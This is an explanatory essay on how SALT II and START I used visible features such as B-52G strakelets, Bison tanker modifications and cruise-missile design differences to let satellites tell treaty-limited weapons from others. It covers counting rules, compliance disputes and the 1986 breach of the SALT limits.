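# Functionally Related Observable Differences: Making Treaty-Limited Weapons, and Possibly AI Hardware, Distinguishable by Satellite

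## Why treaties checked by satellite needed visible differences

A functionally related observable difference (FROD) is a visible feature of an aircraft that shows whether it can perform a mission that a treaty limits. The term comes from SALT II, the 1979 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their long-range nuclear forces. Each side meant to check the other's compliance from a distance, mainly with satellite photographs, which show a weapon's shape much better than its performance. Two bombers could look the same from above even if only one carried the missiles that the treaty limited. Negotiators could either count both aircraft or require that they look different.

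### What satellites could and could not show

*The Faces of Verification* (Perry, 1977) describes a deadlock from 1946 to 1970 in which the United States insisted on some form of on-site inspection and the Soviet Union usually replied that inspection before general disarmament was an excuse for espionage. By 1965 some American arms control specialists had concluded that they could check limits on missile launchers without inspectors, and after July 1968 the US government was privately ready to accept an agreement on those terms. The first SALT agreements, signed in 1972, therefore left verification to each party's "national technical means". These are a state's own monitoring tools, chiefly satellites but also radars and radio receivers, which it can use without entering the other side's territory. When Perry wrote, neither government had officially explained what the phrase covered, and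 he warned that the published estimates of satellite performance contradicted one another.

One such estimate appears in the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper by Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman of Ohio State University. They wrote that the newest American satellites could approach a ground resolution of six inches to one foot from 100 miles up, though cloud and turbulence usually made the pictures worse. That resolution is ample for finding a missile silo under construction, a submarine in its yard or a bomber on an airfield, and Milburn and Watman judged satellites best suited to checking the treaty's numerical limits. They also thought a secret new weapon very unlikely to stay secret, because it would have to pass through development, testing, production and deployment. Even if American intelligence had only a 50 percent chance of noticing each stage, it would miss all four about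 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴). This calculation assumes that the stages are independent, which they would not be under a well-organised deception. It also applies only to whole new weapons, since a government that fits new equipment inside a bomber it already owns skips most of those stages.

Satellites could not see inside a missile's casing. Many missiles of the 1970s carried multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which are warheads that one missile can send to separate targets. Perry called the ability of national technical means to tell such a missile from a similar one with a single warhead "nonexistent". A missile's outer dimensions could be measured, but he thought they were a poor guide to its accuracy or its warheads. He also did not believe that any feasible inspection could establish the range of a cruise missile, a small pilotless aircraft that carries a warhead.

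Flight tests filled part of the gap. Radars could follow the warheads as a test missile released them, and receivers could pick up telemetry, the radio signals that report a missile's performance to its engineers. *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal 1982), a study for the US Congress, cites testimony by Defense Secretary Harold Brown that a weapon needs 20 to 30 tests before its owner can consider it reliable, enough for the other side to learn its main characteristics. But knowing what a type of missile could do didn't tell the other side what a particular silo held a year later.

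People who disagreed about the treaty still agreed on this limit. *The Battle Over Verification* (Bennett and Kupperman, 1979) is a pair of newspaper articles, one for the treaty and one against it. Paul Bennett, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, wrote that American cameras could capture details as small as a golf ball, a much finer resolution than Milburn and Watman gave. Charles Kupperman, of the Committee on the Present Danger, answered that no camera could look inside a building or under canvas, or establish a cruise missile's range or its type of warhead. But for the limits on MIRVs, Bennett too relied on flight tests and counting rules, and did not claim that a photograph could show the warheads on a deployed missile.

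Aircraft raised the same difficulty, because a bomber's range depends on fuel, flight profile and tankers as well as on its airframe. The Soviet Tu-22M, which NATO called Backfire, is the clearest example. *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (Croker, 1980) reports that a prototype was seen on the ground at Kazan in July 1970. Early analysis gave it a maximum range of 4,775 to 5,200 nautical miles, enough for an intercontinental flight, but the first version had a shorter range. Observers knew about its swing wings, engine inlets and aerial refuelling probe. In 1975 the Central Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency still disagreed about the aircraft, which helped to convince the chief American negotiator that the case for counting it as a heavy bomber was weak. The estimates he received left out refuelling because Washington did not want its own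 tanker fleet discussed in the talks. The United States eventually conceded that Backfire would not count, and years of observing the aircraft's exterior had still not settled what it was for.

### SALT II and its ceilings

President Jimmy Carter and General Secretary Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty, and the United States never ratified it. Both governments still observed it as a political commitment. According to a Federation of American Scientists history, Carter announced in 1980 that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. President Ronald Reagan kept that policy even after accusing the Soviet Union of violations in 1984 and 1985. On 26 May 1986, he declared that the SALT limits would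 no longer guide American decisions about strategic forces.

The limits were nested and covered intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs), air-launched ballistic missiles, and heavy bombers. At signing, the heavy bomber category consisted of the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev.

| What each side counted | Ceiling |
|---|---|
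| ICBM and SLBM launchers, heavy bombers and air-to-surface ballistic missiles | 2,400 at first, 2,250 by the end of 1981 |
| Within that total: launchers of missiles with MIRVs, and heavy bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
| Within the 1,320: launchers of missiles with MIRVs | 1,200 |
| Within the 1,200: launchers of ICBMs with MIRVs | 820 |

A cruise missile counted as long-range if it could fly more than 600 kilometres. The two sides also kept an agreed data base of weapon numbers, but the United States did not rely on it for verification. A satellite can simply count what the first of the four ceilings limits, but the other three depend on what a missile or bomber carries.

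### The type rule

Because payloads were hidden, the negotiators counted weapons by type. Most of the counting rules are in a set of agreed statements and common understandings that Carter and Brezhnev signed along with the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979).

Once a country has flight-tested a type of ICBM or SLBM with two or more independently targetable warheads, the treaty counts every missile of that type as having MIRVs, even if the country has also tested it with a single warhead. Any launcher that "contains or launches" such a missile counts as a MIRV launcher, and so do "all launchers of that type". Lowenthal gives the American slogan for this rule as "once MIRVed, all MIRVed". All these launchers, except those used only for tests and training, come under the ceilings of 1,320 and 1,200.

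Under this rule, neither side has to determine what a particular silo holds today, which satellites could not show. Each side needs to know only which type the silo belongs to and whether anyone has ever seen that type with MIRVs. The treaty applied the same approach to cruise missiles and bombers. If one cruise missile flew more than 600 kilometres, every missile of its type counted as long-range, and for bombers the treaty counted "types of bombers equipped for" long-range cruise missiles.

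The rule overcounts wherever a country has given the limited capability to only part of a fleet. Lowenthal calculated how large the error could be under a future treaty that limited warheads and counted each missile as carrying the largest number its type had ever carried in a test. The United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each, or 1,650 in all, but they would count as 3,850 because the type had been tested with seven. Similarly, 58 Soviet SS-18 missiles with one warhead each would count as 812 warheads, because the type had reportedly shown that it could release 14. Lowenthal also noticed that the rule would create a perverse incentive, since a country whose missiles each count as seven warheads has a reason to load seven.

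A country could correct the figure with a promise. In SALT II, for example, the United States stated that it would not deploy Minuteman III with more than three warheads. Lowenthal doubted that either side would accept such promises once forces were smaller and a hidden surplus mattered more.

Overcounting bombers would have reduced the number of missile launchers a country could keep. A country that used its full allowance of 1,200 launchers for missiles with MIRVs had room for 120 bombers under the ceiling of 1,320. Suppose it owned 200 bombers of one type and wanted to put long-range cruise missiles on 50 of them. Under the type rule, all 200 would count, so the country would have to give up 80 MIRV launchers or forgo the cruise missiles. If the 50 looked different from the rest, and the other side could confirm it, only those 50 would count.

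### Functionally related and externally observable differences

SALT II allowed for this in the Fourth Agreed Statement to Article II, paragraph 3. The statement confirms the type rule, under which every bomber of a heavy bomber type is a heavy bomber, but exempts an aircraft if it has "functionally related observable differences which indicate that" it cannot perform the mission in question. The three missions are those of a heavy bomber, a carrier of long-range cruise missiles, and a carrier of air-to-surface ballistic missiles.

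The First Common Understanding to the same paragraph defines FRODs as differences in the observable features of airplanes that indicate whether or not they can perform one of the three missions. The feature must bear on ability, so an aircraft does not qualify merely because it is carrying no cruise missiles at the moment. The absence of a bomb bay that its sister aircraft use would be a functional difference, but a distinctive coat of paint would not. The feature must also be "verifiable by national technical means", which excludes wiring, software or anything else that only a person inside the aircraft could find.

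The same understanding permits "cooperative measures", steps an aircraft's owner takes to make it easier for the other side to check the aircraft by satellite, but it does not list any. Perry mentions a reported precedent from missile verification, a Soviet commitment to display special handling equipment beside silos receiving SS-18s with MIRVs.

The negotiators accepted a weaker standard for existing heavy bombers. A B-52, B-1, Tupolev-95 or Myasishchev could stay out of the cruise-missile or ballistic-missile category if it had "externally observable differences" from the aircraft that carried those weapons. The treaty does not define this phrase or require that the difference indicate what the aircraft can do, so a change of outline with no bearing on the mission would qualify. Such a feature serves as a label, which an analyst can use to identify an aircraft's group only if the owner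 has applied it honestly.

The concession exempted a B-52 without cruise missiles only from the ceiling of 1,320. The aircraft was still a heavy bomber and counted toward the 2,250. An aircraft of any type needed a functionally related observable difference (FROD) to leave the heavy bomber category. The Soviet Myasishchev tankers faced this requirement, while the weaker test would matter for the American B-52G. Under Article VI, the parties also agreed to use FRODs as the basis of their procedures for removing converted bombers from the count.

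### Keeping the features in view

A visible feature doesn't help verification if its owner is allowed to hide it or blind the satellite's camera. Article XV therefore forbids each party to interfere with the other's national technical means or to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". The accompanying understandings extend the ban to weapons tests and prohibit encrypting telemetry or using shelters over ICBM silos where this would impede verification.

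The ban exempts current construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul practices, so neither side had to make work inside its factories visible to satellites. Perry notes that the 1972 agreements contained the same exemption and that Americans believed the Soviet Union had taken unfair advantage of it. SALT II partly worked around the problem by counting a bomber converted into a cruise-missile carrier from the moment it left the shop or plant, when a satellite could first photograph the result.

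Complaints went to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint US-Soviet body. Lowenthal stresses that it was a place for negotiation, without the powers of a court. To prove a violation, the government that complained might also have to disclose how good its satellites were.

### Five questions about any visible difference

SALT II's two phrases separate features that must be tied to capability from features that need not be, but a feature can also fail in other ways. Asking five questions reveals the main problems, and the same questions apply to a bomber, a submarine or a building full of AI chips.

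1. What does the feature show? It may indicate that a weapon cannot do something, or only that its owner has assigned it to a group.
2. Is it tied to capability? If the weapon would perform equally well with or without the feature, the other side is relying on the owner's word about which weapons have it.
3. Who can see it? A feature that is plain to an inspector at arm's length may be invisible from orbit, and a treaty without inspectors can use only what its parties' satellites record.
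4. What does it cost to fake or undo? Perry observed that evasion grows more attractive as the reward rises and as the chance of discovery and the likely penalty fall. A modification that takes months in a plant gives the other side time to notice and respond; one that a ground crew can reverse overnight does not.
5. What else does it reveal? Soviet negotiators had rejected inspection as a cover for espionage, and any owner will resist a feature, or a way of checking it, that exposes more of the weapon than the treaty needs.

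## How SALT II told bombers apart: Soviet tankers, patrol aircraft and the B-52G

SALT II's most specific requirement for functionally related observable differences (FRODs) concerned Soviet tankers. The Soviet Union used some of its Myasishchev long-range bombers, which the United States called Bison, to refuel other aircraft in flight. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* required the Soviet Union to give FRODs to the 31 such tankers that existed at signing, within six months of the treaty's entry into force. These differences had to indicate that the tankers could not perform a heavy bomber's mission.

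The tankers needed such a feature because the treaty's definition of a bomber covered all airplanes of types "initially constructed to be equipped for bombs or missiles". A Bison therefore belonged to a bomber type even if it now carried only fuel. The 31 tankers were a significant number for the Soviet Union, which declared 156 heavy bombers at signing, according to the official data that FAS (1979) reproduces.

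The negotiators didn't specify the feature, and the treaty mentions no bomb bay, door or refuelling hose. The promise left the choice to Soviet engineers, and American photo analysts would have had to judge whether the result was convincing. A visible hose would not have met the definition, since an aircraft can carry a hose and still drop bombs. Removing the bomb bay or permanently covering it would have come closer, because the Bison could then no longer drop bombs. The treaty never entered into force, so the deadline never arrived.

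### The dispute over converted Bisons

In 1985 the two governments argued over Bisons that the Soviet Union said it had converted from bombers to tankers more recently. Since the treaty was not in force, the United States held the Soviet Union to the total it had declared at signing, which was 2,504 (1,398 ICBM launchers, 950 SLBM launchers and 156 heavy bombers). In February 1985 President Reagan reported to Congress that the Soviet Union had exceeded this total, violating its political commitment to SALT II. Soviet representatives denied it in the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body that handled complaints. In a letter on 5 August, the Soviet commissioner added that the Soviet Union had converted old Myasishchev bombers (Bisons) into tankers as new bombers with cruise missiles entered service. The commissioner wrote that the conversions followed Soviet practice from before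 the treaty, and that the Soviet Union was now destroying some of the tankers as they wore out.

The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985), a declassified paper in which American agencies prepared for the commission's October session, quotes this letter and sets out a reply. The agencies agreed that the American commissioner should reject the Soviet account and could then ask how the Soviet Union had converted the aircraft, how many it had converted, and how anyone would distinguish the new tankers from bombers. If the answer was FRODs, the commissioner could ask what they were.

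If American analysts had to ask what the difference was, either the Soviet Union had not made one or the satellites had not detected it. The question may also have been meant to make the Soviet side commit to a specific feature that analysts could then look for.

According to the Defense Department's contribution to the CIA paper, U.S. intelligence agencies agreed that the Soviet Union had converted a small number of Bisons into tankers, but judged that other aircraft it described as tankers were really bombers. The State Department put the disputed group at up to 30. The analysts could evidently tell some tankers from bombers, and the proposed reply went further than the intelligence by rejecting the claim of conversion without qualification. Thirty aircraft were only about 1 percent of the Soviet total of 2,504, so the dispute was more about Soviet good faith than the military balance.

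The agencies could not agree on a remedy. In 1979 negotiators had worked on the procedures that SALT II required for removing converted bombers from the count, but the two governments never completed them. The State Department now wanted to use that work to settle which bombers counted, in exchange for a submarine-dismantling procedure Moscow had requested. It also wanted to ban the conversion of heavy bombers into tankers or any other uncounted type. The ban would have ended the use of FRODs for future conversions, because no visible feature could then have removed a bomber from the count.

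The Office of the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the deal. They argued that the Soviet Union was obliged to remove the excess weapons anyway, and that agreed procedures would not resolve a dispute over whether particular aircraft were tankers or bombers. The second argument is weak for future conversions, because both sides would have known what to look for in a photograph if a procedure had specified the alteration. The American commissioner thought it was more dangerous to leave the procedures unfinished, because the Soviet Union could then keep applying its own criteria for what counted.

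The American compliance reports then dropped the subject. After Reagan abandoned the SALT limits in 1986, he explained in *National Security Decision Directive 260*, which the State Department has published, that the body of the next report would no longer cover Soviet activities under SALT II. Reagan's *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives and the President* (1987) left them out again.

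### The Tu-142 exemption

The negotiators treated another Soviet aircraft, the Tupolev-142, much more leniently. It hunts submarines but is closely related to the Tupolev-95 bomber, so under the type rule every Tupolev-142 might have counted as a heavy bomber. An agreed statement therefore declares that Tupolev-142s "in their current configuration" are a separate type. It also exempts them from the provision on FRODs, so the Soviet Union did not have to add or remove anything.

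This exemption depended on American analysts already knowing what a Tupolev-142 looked like in 1979. It covered only the aircraft's "current" configuration, so a Tupolev-142 rebuilt to carry bombs or cruise missiles would no longer be exempt. But the treaty did not list the features of that configuration, and it expressly allowed the Soviet Union to improve the aircraft as an anti-submarine system. An analyst who noticed a new bulge or a longer weapons bay would have had to decide whether it was a permitted improvement or the start of a conversion to a bomber. The treaty also set no limit on the number of Tupolev-142s, whereas the promise about the Bison tankers covered exactly 31 aircraft.

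Both governments seem to have recognised that others might try to apply the exemption too broadly. They added that it set no precedent for deciding which future aircraft types were heavy bombers, or for applying the FROD rule to them.

### Test aircraft

SALT II also used FRODs to mark airplanes that did have a capability the treaty limited. The treaty banned flight tests of long-range cruise missiles from aircraft other than bombers, but a country developing a missile might want to launch it from a converted transport. Each side could therefore equip up to 16 airplanes to test such missiles, or air-to-surface ballistic missiles, without the airplanes counting toward the treaty's overall ceiling.

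A converted transport would have raised doubts about all the ordinary transports of its type. The treaty therefore required FRODs between test airplanes and airplanes of the same type that could not carry the missiles. Each side had six months from the treaty's entry into force to give FRODs to any airplanes other than heavy bombers that it had used in cruise missile tests before 7 March 1979, or stop using them for tests. Each side also had to report how many test airplanes of each type it was using, and it could replace one only if it was dismantled or accidentally destroyed.

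These rules work well for an owner who wants to keep ordinary transports free of suspicion. They protect less against an owner who wants a secret seventeenth test airplane, because that owner would leave off the distinguishing feature. The airplane may be able to launch missiles just as well without a special mark, whereas a Bison needs a usable bomb bay for bombing. The owner could not leave off a feature that the missile equipment itself requires, and the fairings that the US Air Force chose for the B-52G partly met this condition.

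### The B-52G's strakelets

When the Air Force began to fit B-52Gs with cruise missiles, it also added strakelets, which are small fairings where the front of the wing meets the fuselage. The General Accounting Office's *Opportunities to Reduce the Cost of Some B-52 Modifications* (1982) explains that the United States chose the strakelets to distinguish the converted B-52Gs from B-52s not yet converted.

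The Air Force first planned to convert 172 B-52Gs, and would have needed the strakelets only until it finished the last one. In October 1981, after Reagan approved the new B-1B bomber, it cut the number to 105. The other 67 would still be assigned to fly through Soviet air defences and drop bombs, and would also take over conventional bombing from the older B-52Ds, which were due to retire by the end of 1986. The United States therefore needed a lasting way to tell the two groups of B-52Gs apart.

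SALT II required only an externally observable difference for the B-52G, because the B-52 was an existing type of heavy bomber. The strakelets went somewhat further, because they also had a function related to the mission. Their enlarged air inlets supplied more cooling air to the aircraft's systems, including those that supported the cruise missiles.

Strakelets were still only loosely tied to carrying cruise missiles. Air Force engineers told GAO that the later B-52H did not need them for cooling, although it was going to carry cruise missiles too. Carrying the missiles therefore did not in itself require strakelets, and the B-52G needed more air because of its own cooling system. GAO did not report that a B-52G without strakelets would be unable to launch a missile. A Soviet analyst who saw strakelets could be confident that the aircraft was a carrier, since the United States had no reason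 to inflate its own count. If the aircraft had none, the analyst had to trust that the Air Force had not fitted the missile equipment anyway and accepted poorer cooling.

The electronics inside the aircraft made this trust more important. The Air Force was installing new navigation and bombing equipment in its B-52Gs and B-52Hs, partly because cruise missiles required it. It planned to install the complete set even in the 67 B-52Gs that would not carry the missiles. The set included a third computer, which those 67 did not need, and a backup inertial navigation system, which would allow a missile launch to succeed if the main system failed. GAO proposed leaving both items out of the 67 aircraft, which it estimated would save $21.6 million. Air Force officials replied that this would require new software and more flight tests, and that having two versions of the equipment would make training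 and support more expensive.

The Defense Department rejected the proposal. That was reasonable for its purposes, but it kept the two groups of B-52Gs more alike inside than their missions required. If the Air Force had wanted to convert one of the 67 secretly, it would have had less work to do. Satellites could not have seen this internal similarity, and the strakelets did not indicate it.

The strakelets also didn't show how many missiles a bomber carried. SALT II dealt with this through another type rule, which treated each cruise-missile bomber as carrying the most missiles that any bomber of its type was equipped for. The two sides also agreed not to equip any bomber of an existing type for more than 20. Besides the information the treaty needed, the strakelets revealed where the cruise-missile bombers were based, which the United States could accept more easily than an inspection of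 the missiles or their electronics.

### A cheaper mark for the B-52H

The October 1981 plan also gave cruise missiles to all 96 B-52Hs, and the Air Force intended to put strakelets on each one. This would have cost $35 million between 1983 and 1990, or about $365,000 per aircraft. GAO doubted that the spending was necessary. Air Force officials had told its auditors that the B-52H already looked different from other B-52s because of its larger turbofan engines, and that the Soviet Union had recognised this difference in the talks leading to SALT II. If the treaty required anything more, GAO suggested that "a special marking" might be enough. It urged Weinberger not to let the Air Force install the strakelets until he was satisfied that they were necessary and nothing cheaper would do.

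SALT II allowed a special marking on a B-52 as long as satellites could see it, and such a marking would have been a pure label. A ground crew can remove paint more easily than a fairing, but this matters less because an owner who wants to hide a carrier can leave off either one. On a B-52H, which did not need the extra cooling, the strakelet would also have been a label, but a much more expensive one.

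However, GAO's argument had a gap, because the engines identified an aircraft as a B-52H but did not show whether the Air Force had converted it to carry cruise missiles. This would not matter once all 96 carried them. But as soon as the first one was ready, the type rule would count every B-52H, unless some other feature distinguished the converted aircraft.

GAO's online record of the letter lists the recommendation on strakelets as implemented but doesn't describe what the Pentagon did. AirVectors, an aviation history website, gives an account consistent with that record. It reports that the B-52Hs never received strakelets, but that each converted aircraft got a pair of "elephant ear" antennas on its rear fuselage solely as a recognition feature. The site is a weak source for such a detail. If it is right, the United States marked one model with a partly functional feature and the other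 with dummy antennas, and both satisfied the treaty's weaker test.

### What the difference was worth

Because of the strakelets, fewer American bombers counted toward the ceiling of 1,320 on MIRV launchers and cruise-missile bombers. In June 1979 the United States declared 550 ICBM and 496 SLBM launchers for missiles with MIRVs, a total of 1,046, which left room for 274 cruise-missile bombers.

If the type rule had applied to the B-52G as a single group, all 172 would have counted as soon as the Air Force converted one, leaving 102 places. With a visible difference, only the 105 converted aircraft counted, leaving 169. The difference freed 67 places, one for each B-52G without cruise missiles. The United States could use each place for another bomber or a missile launcher. Four Poseidon submarines, with 16 tubes each, carried 64 launchers.

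On the 1979 figures, the United States did not need the saving, because 172 B-52Gs and 96 B-52Hs would have fitted under the ceiling of 1,320 with six places to spare. But the Navy was adding Trident submarines, each with 24 launchers. *Nuclear weapons* (Arkin, Burrows and colleagues, 1986) lists 550 Minuteman III missiles and 648 submarine missiles, all with multiple warheads, for a total of 1,198. By November 1986 the total had fallen to 1,190. We can infer this figure because the 131st bomber was the first to exceed the ceiling, so the other 130 bombers and the launchers must have added up to exactly 1,320.

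| Bombers counted as cruise-missile carriers | With 1,046 launchers (June 1979) | With 1,190 launchers (November 1986) |
|---|---|---|
| All 172 B-52Gs | 102 places left | 42 over the ceiling |
| Only the 105 converted B-52Gs | 169 places left | 25 places left |
| All 172 B-52Gs and all 96 B-52Hs | 6 places left | 138 over the ceiling |
| 105 B-52Gs and all 96 B-52Hs | 73 places left | 71 over the ceiling |

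The table's 1986 column shows that counting every B-52G would have been enough to break the ceiling, and the United States would have had to dismantle missile launchers to make room for bombers that carried no cruise missiles. The table uses the Air Force's 1982 plan throughout. AirVectors puts the number of B-52Gs that received cruise missiles at 98, which would leave slightly more bombers outside the count.

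These sums also assume that the Soviet Union would accept the B-52G as a separate group. The treaty lists all B-52 models as one type, so on a strict reading the first conversion could have made every B-52 count as a cruise missile carrier. The United States declared 573 heavy bombers, including the B-1, in June 1979, and it had room for only 274 with cruise missiles. Recognised differences between the models therefore mattered even more than the strakelets.

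### The 131st bomber

For several years the United States stayed within the limits by retiring old launchers. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* reported that the 24 launchers on the Trident submarine *Alaska* would raise the American total of MIRV launchers to 1,214, above the separate limit of 1,200. Reagan ordered the Navy to deactivate and dismantle a Poseidon submarine, which brought the total back to 1,198. But the Air Force kept converting bombers to carry cruise missiles. Reagan renounced the limits in May 1986, and the United States exceeded them later that year, when the 131st of these bombers was ready.

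The bomber landed at Carswell Air Force Base in Texas on 28 November 1986. It had external launch fittings and internal equipment for 12 cruise missiles but carried none, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52*. It still counted toward the SALT II limit because the treaty counted bombers equipped for cruise missiles, whether or not they were carrying any. A rule based on the actual load would have required the Soviet Union to photograph each bomber while it was carrying missiles.

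American officials disagreed about when the breach occurred. The Pentagon considered the bomber deployed when it reached Carswell. The Los Angeles Times' *With B-52 Conversion, U.S. Will Exceed SALT II Limits This Week* reported that some officials thought the country had been in technical violation since the aircraft moved outdoors three or four weeks earlier. Another Los Angeles Times (1986) report, from 15 November, said the bomber already had missile pylons and had moved from the conversion hangar to a paint shop. The treaty counted a converted bomber once it left the shop, which supports the earlier date, and Soviet satellites could not have seen when the Air Force considered the aircraft ready for duty.

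The aircraft was probably a B-52H, not a B-52G, as the newspaper called it. Arkin and colleagues reported that the last of the five B-52G wings with cruise missiles had become operational in December 1984, and that the Air Force then prepared to equip four wings of B-52Hs with the missiles. The Air Force had planned to convert only 105 B-52Gs, so a total of 131 must have included at least 26 B-52Hs.

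The American count therefore treated the B-52Hs one at a time. Under the type rule, the first converted B-52H would have added all 96 to roughly 100 B-52Gs. With about 1,190 MIRV launchers in service, the United States would have gone well over the ceiling long before November 1986. To count aircraft individually, it had to be able to point to a visible difference between converted and unconverted B-52Hs, which the engines alone did not provide. The antennas that AirVectors describes would have provided one. Pylons were a poorer guide, because B-52Gs and B-52Hs had already carried the Short Range Attack Missile on pylons under their wings.

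Reagan had announced the breach six months in advance, but the Soviet Union still needed these features to check the American figure by counting the marked bombers and comparing the result with the number of launchers in silos and submarines. The evidence was all on the outside of the aircraft and would have been the same if the United States had said nothing.

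## Cruise missiles, whose range and warhead do not show

SALT II limited bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles, and strakelets helped Soviet analysts find the converted B-52Gs. The treaty still needed a rule for deciding which missiles were long-range, and photographs helped much less with missiles than with bombers.

### What the shell hides

A cruise missile usually has its warhead and guidance system at the front, its engine at the rear and fuel in most of the space between. *Monitoring Limits on Sea-Launched Cruise Missiles* (1992), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), shows how much the range can vary within this layout. The US Navy's Tomahawk could fly roughly 2,500 to 3,000 kilometres with a nuclear warhead, but only about 1,300 with 1,000 pounds of conventional explosive. The Navy planned to extend the conventional version's range by about half by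 fitting a smaller warhead and filling the spare space with fuel. All these versions had similar airframes, and OTA knew of no external sign that would show whether an airframe was built for a nuclear or a conventional missile.

The missiles are also small. The US Air Force's nuclear AGM-86B is 20 feet 9 inches long and about two feet across, according to FAS's *AGM-86 Air-Launched Cruise Missile*, and its wings stay folded until launch. At the resolution of six inches to one foot that Milburn and Watman attributed to the best American satellites, its body would be two to four pixels wide. An analyst might recognise the missile in the open, but would probably not see a seam or a small hatch. The Tomahawk was even harder to examine, because it reached the Navy in a sealed container that was also its launch tube.

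Flight tests revealed less about cruise missiles than about ballistic missiles. OTA pointed out that a country could test a cruise missile at full range by flying it in loops over a small area when no satellite was overhead, or could confirm that it worked with a shorter flight. The country could also withhold the telemetry. The United States and the Soviet Union later agreed not to withhold telemetry from ballistic missile tests, but the United States did not want the same rule for cruise missiles.

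### The 600-kilometre rule

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II) sets a 600-kilometre threshold for long-range cruise missiles and defines range as the greatest distance a missile can cover in its standard design mode, "flying until fuel exhaustion". A test flight of more than 600 kilometres made the whole type long-range, but a shorter flight did not show that a missile was below the threshold. A missile that flew 500 kilometres and came down with fuel to spare could still be long-range.

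A short-range missile could avoid being grouped with a long-range type if "externally observable design features" distinguished the two. The treaty did not require those features to be related to range. A much smaller body would have been related, because it could not hold enough fuel for a long flight. A differently shaped nose would only have shown which type the missile was declared to be, and the other side would have had to trust that its range really was short.

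The treaty had a similar exemption for drones, since an airframe that carries a camera may also be able to carry a warhead. An unarmed, pilotless vehicle did not count as a cruise missile if its external design distinguished it from one. But once a country had tested or deployed any vehicle of that type as a weapon, all vehicles of that type counted as weapons. Neither side could convert drones into long-range cruise missiles or the reverse, because a missile converted into a drone would have kept the missile's shell and made the two harder to tell apart. Both governments also stated that they had no plans to launch long-range drones from aircraft, other than target drones, and promised to give notice well in advance if that changed, so the exemption was unlikely to matter much for long-range vehicles.

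SALT II defined cruise missiles as "weapon-delivery vehicles" and made no exception for conventional ones, so nobody had to determine which kind of warhead a missile carried. The disadvantage was that a bomber equipped only for conventional long-range missiles would have counted toward a ceiling meant for nuclear forces.

### How START I counted air-launched missiles

START I, which the two countries signed in 1991, kept the 600-kilometre threshold, although the United States had tried to raise it. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records an argument about the threshold in Washington on 9 December 1987. Admiral John Howe proposed 1,500 kilometres, because better Soviet air defences were forcing American bombers to launch from farther away. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, replied that the reach of an air-launched cruise missile (ALCM)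 depended on its bomber. A bomber that flew 7,000 kilometres and then released a 600-kilometre missile could hit a target 7,600 kilometres away.

The two sides also disagreed about how many missiles to count for each bomber. The Soviet side wanted to work out the number from flight tests, joint inspections of bombers and, if necessary, demonstration flights. Ronald Lehman, an American negotiator, objected that a bomber's load could change from day to day and proposed writing an agreed number into the treaty.

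START I adopted the American approach. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, an official American commentary, each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear ALCMs counted as ten warheads but could carry up to 20 missiles. Each of the first 180 such Soviet bombers counted as eight and could carry up to 16. Up to 1,500 American and 1,440 Soviet warheads could therefore go uncounted, a large number given the treaty's limit of 6,000 per side. In return, each side had to identify only the bombers equipped to carry ALCMs and did not have to count the missiles. The treaty put no limit on the number of ALCMs in storage.

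### Conventional missiles in nuclear shells

START I's special counting rules for ALCM carriers applied only to bombers equipped for nuclear missiles, so the treaty had to separate nuclear from conventional ALCMs, which it did partly by date. Every long-range ALCM of a type tested from a heavy bomber by the end of 1988 counted as nuclear, whatever its warhead. A conventional type first tested later was exempt only if it was "distinguishable" from nuclear ones.

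The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Definitions Annex* defines that word as different "on the basis of the totality of functional and external differences". Satellites were to observe these differences if they could, and inspectors were to look for them if the satellite evidence was inconclusive. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* adds that a functional difference was always required, and that if it was inside the missile, the owner had to provide an external difference as well. The owner would list these features when it notified the other side of the new missile, and would demonstrate them at an exhibition. The other side could complain to a joint commission if the features were not meaningful.

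This test was stricter than SALT II's because it required a real difference in function as well as a label, but looser because the label did not have to be visible to satellites. A mark that only an inspector can see helps identify a missile once the inspector has reached it, but it does not help anyone find a hidden one. The treaty commentary gives only one example of a missile that might have qualified, a conventional American system called Tacit Rainbow, which the United States cancelled.

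The United States did use a conventional missile, the AGM-86C, which the Air Force made by modifying nuclear AGM-86Bs. The warhead and guidance were different, but the B-52H carried both versions in the same arrangement, so the bomber did not reveal the warhead either. FAS reports that the B-52H could carry 20 AGM-86Cs, six on each of two pylons and eight on a rotary launcher inside the aircraft. The range did change, however. CSIS's *AGM-86 Air-Launched Cruise Missile (ALCM)* puts the AGM-86C's range at 1,200 kilometres, about half the AGM-86B's, because of its heavier warhead.

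Under the date rule, the AGM-86C should have counted as nuclear. The AGM-86B had been in service since 1982, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AGM-86 Air-Launched Cruise Missile (ALCM)* dates the first conventional conversions to 1987, so both versions appeared before the deadline. The AGM-86C's range of 1,200 kilometres was below the threshold Howe wanted but well above 600 kilometres.

This classification had little effect on the United States as long as only the B-52 carried the missile, because START I already counted B-52s equipped for nuclear ALCMs and did not count the missiles themselves. It would have mattered for other aircraft, such as the B-2, a newer bomber that the treaty kept out of the ALCM category only while the United States had not tested a long-range nuclear ALCM from one. Test-launching an AGM-86C from a B-2, even with a conventional warhead, would have ended that exclusion.

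The rule did not stop the U.S. Air Force from converting another 200 surplus nuclear missiles into conventional ones in 1996, 1997 and 2001. According to CSIS, the United States fired 494 AGM-86Cs in five conflicts between 1991 and 2003, and it retired the last ones in 2019.

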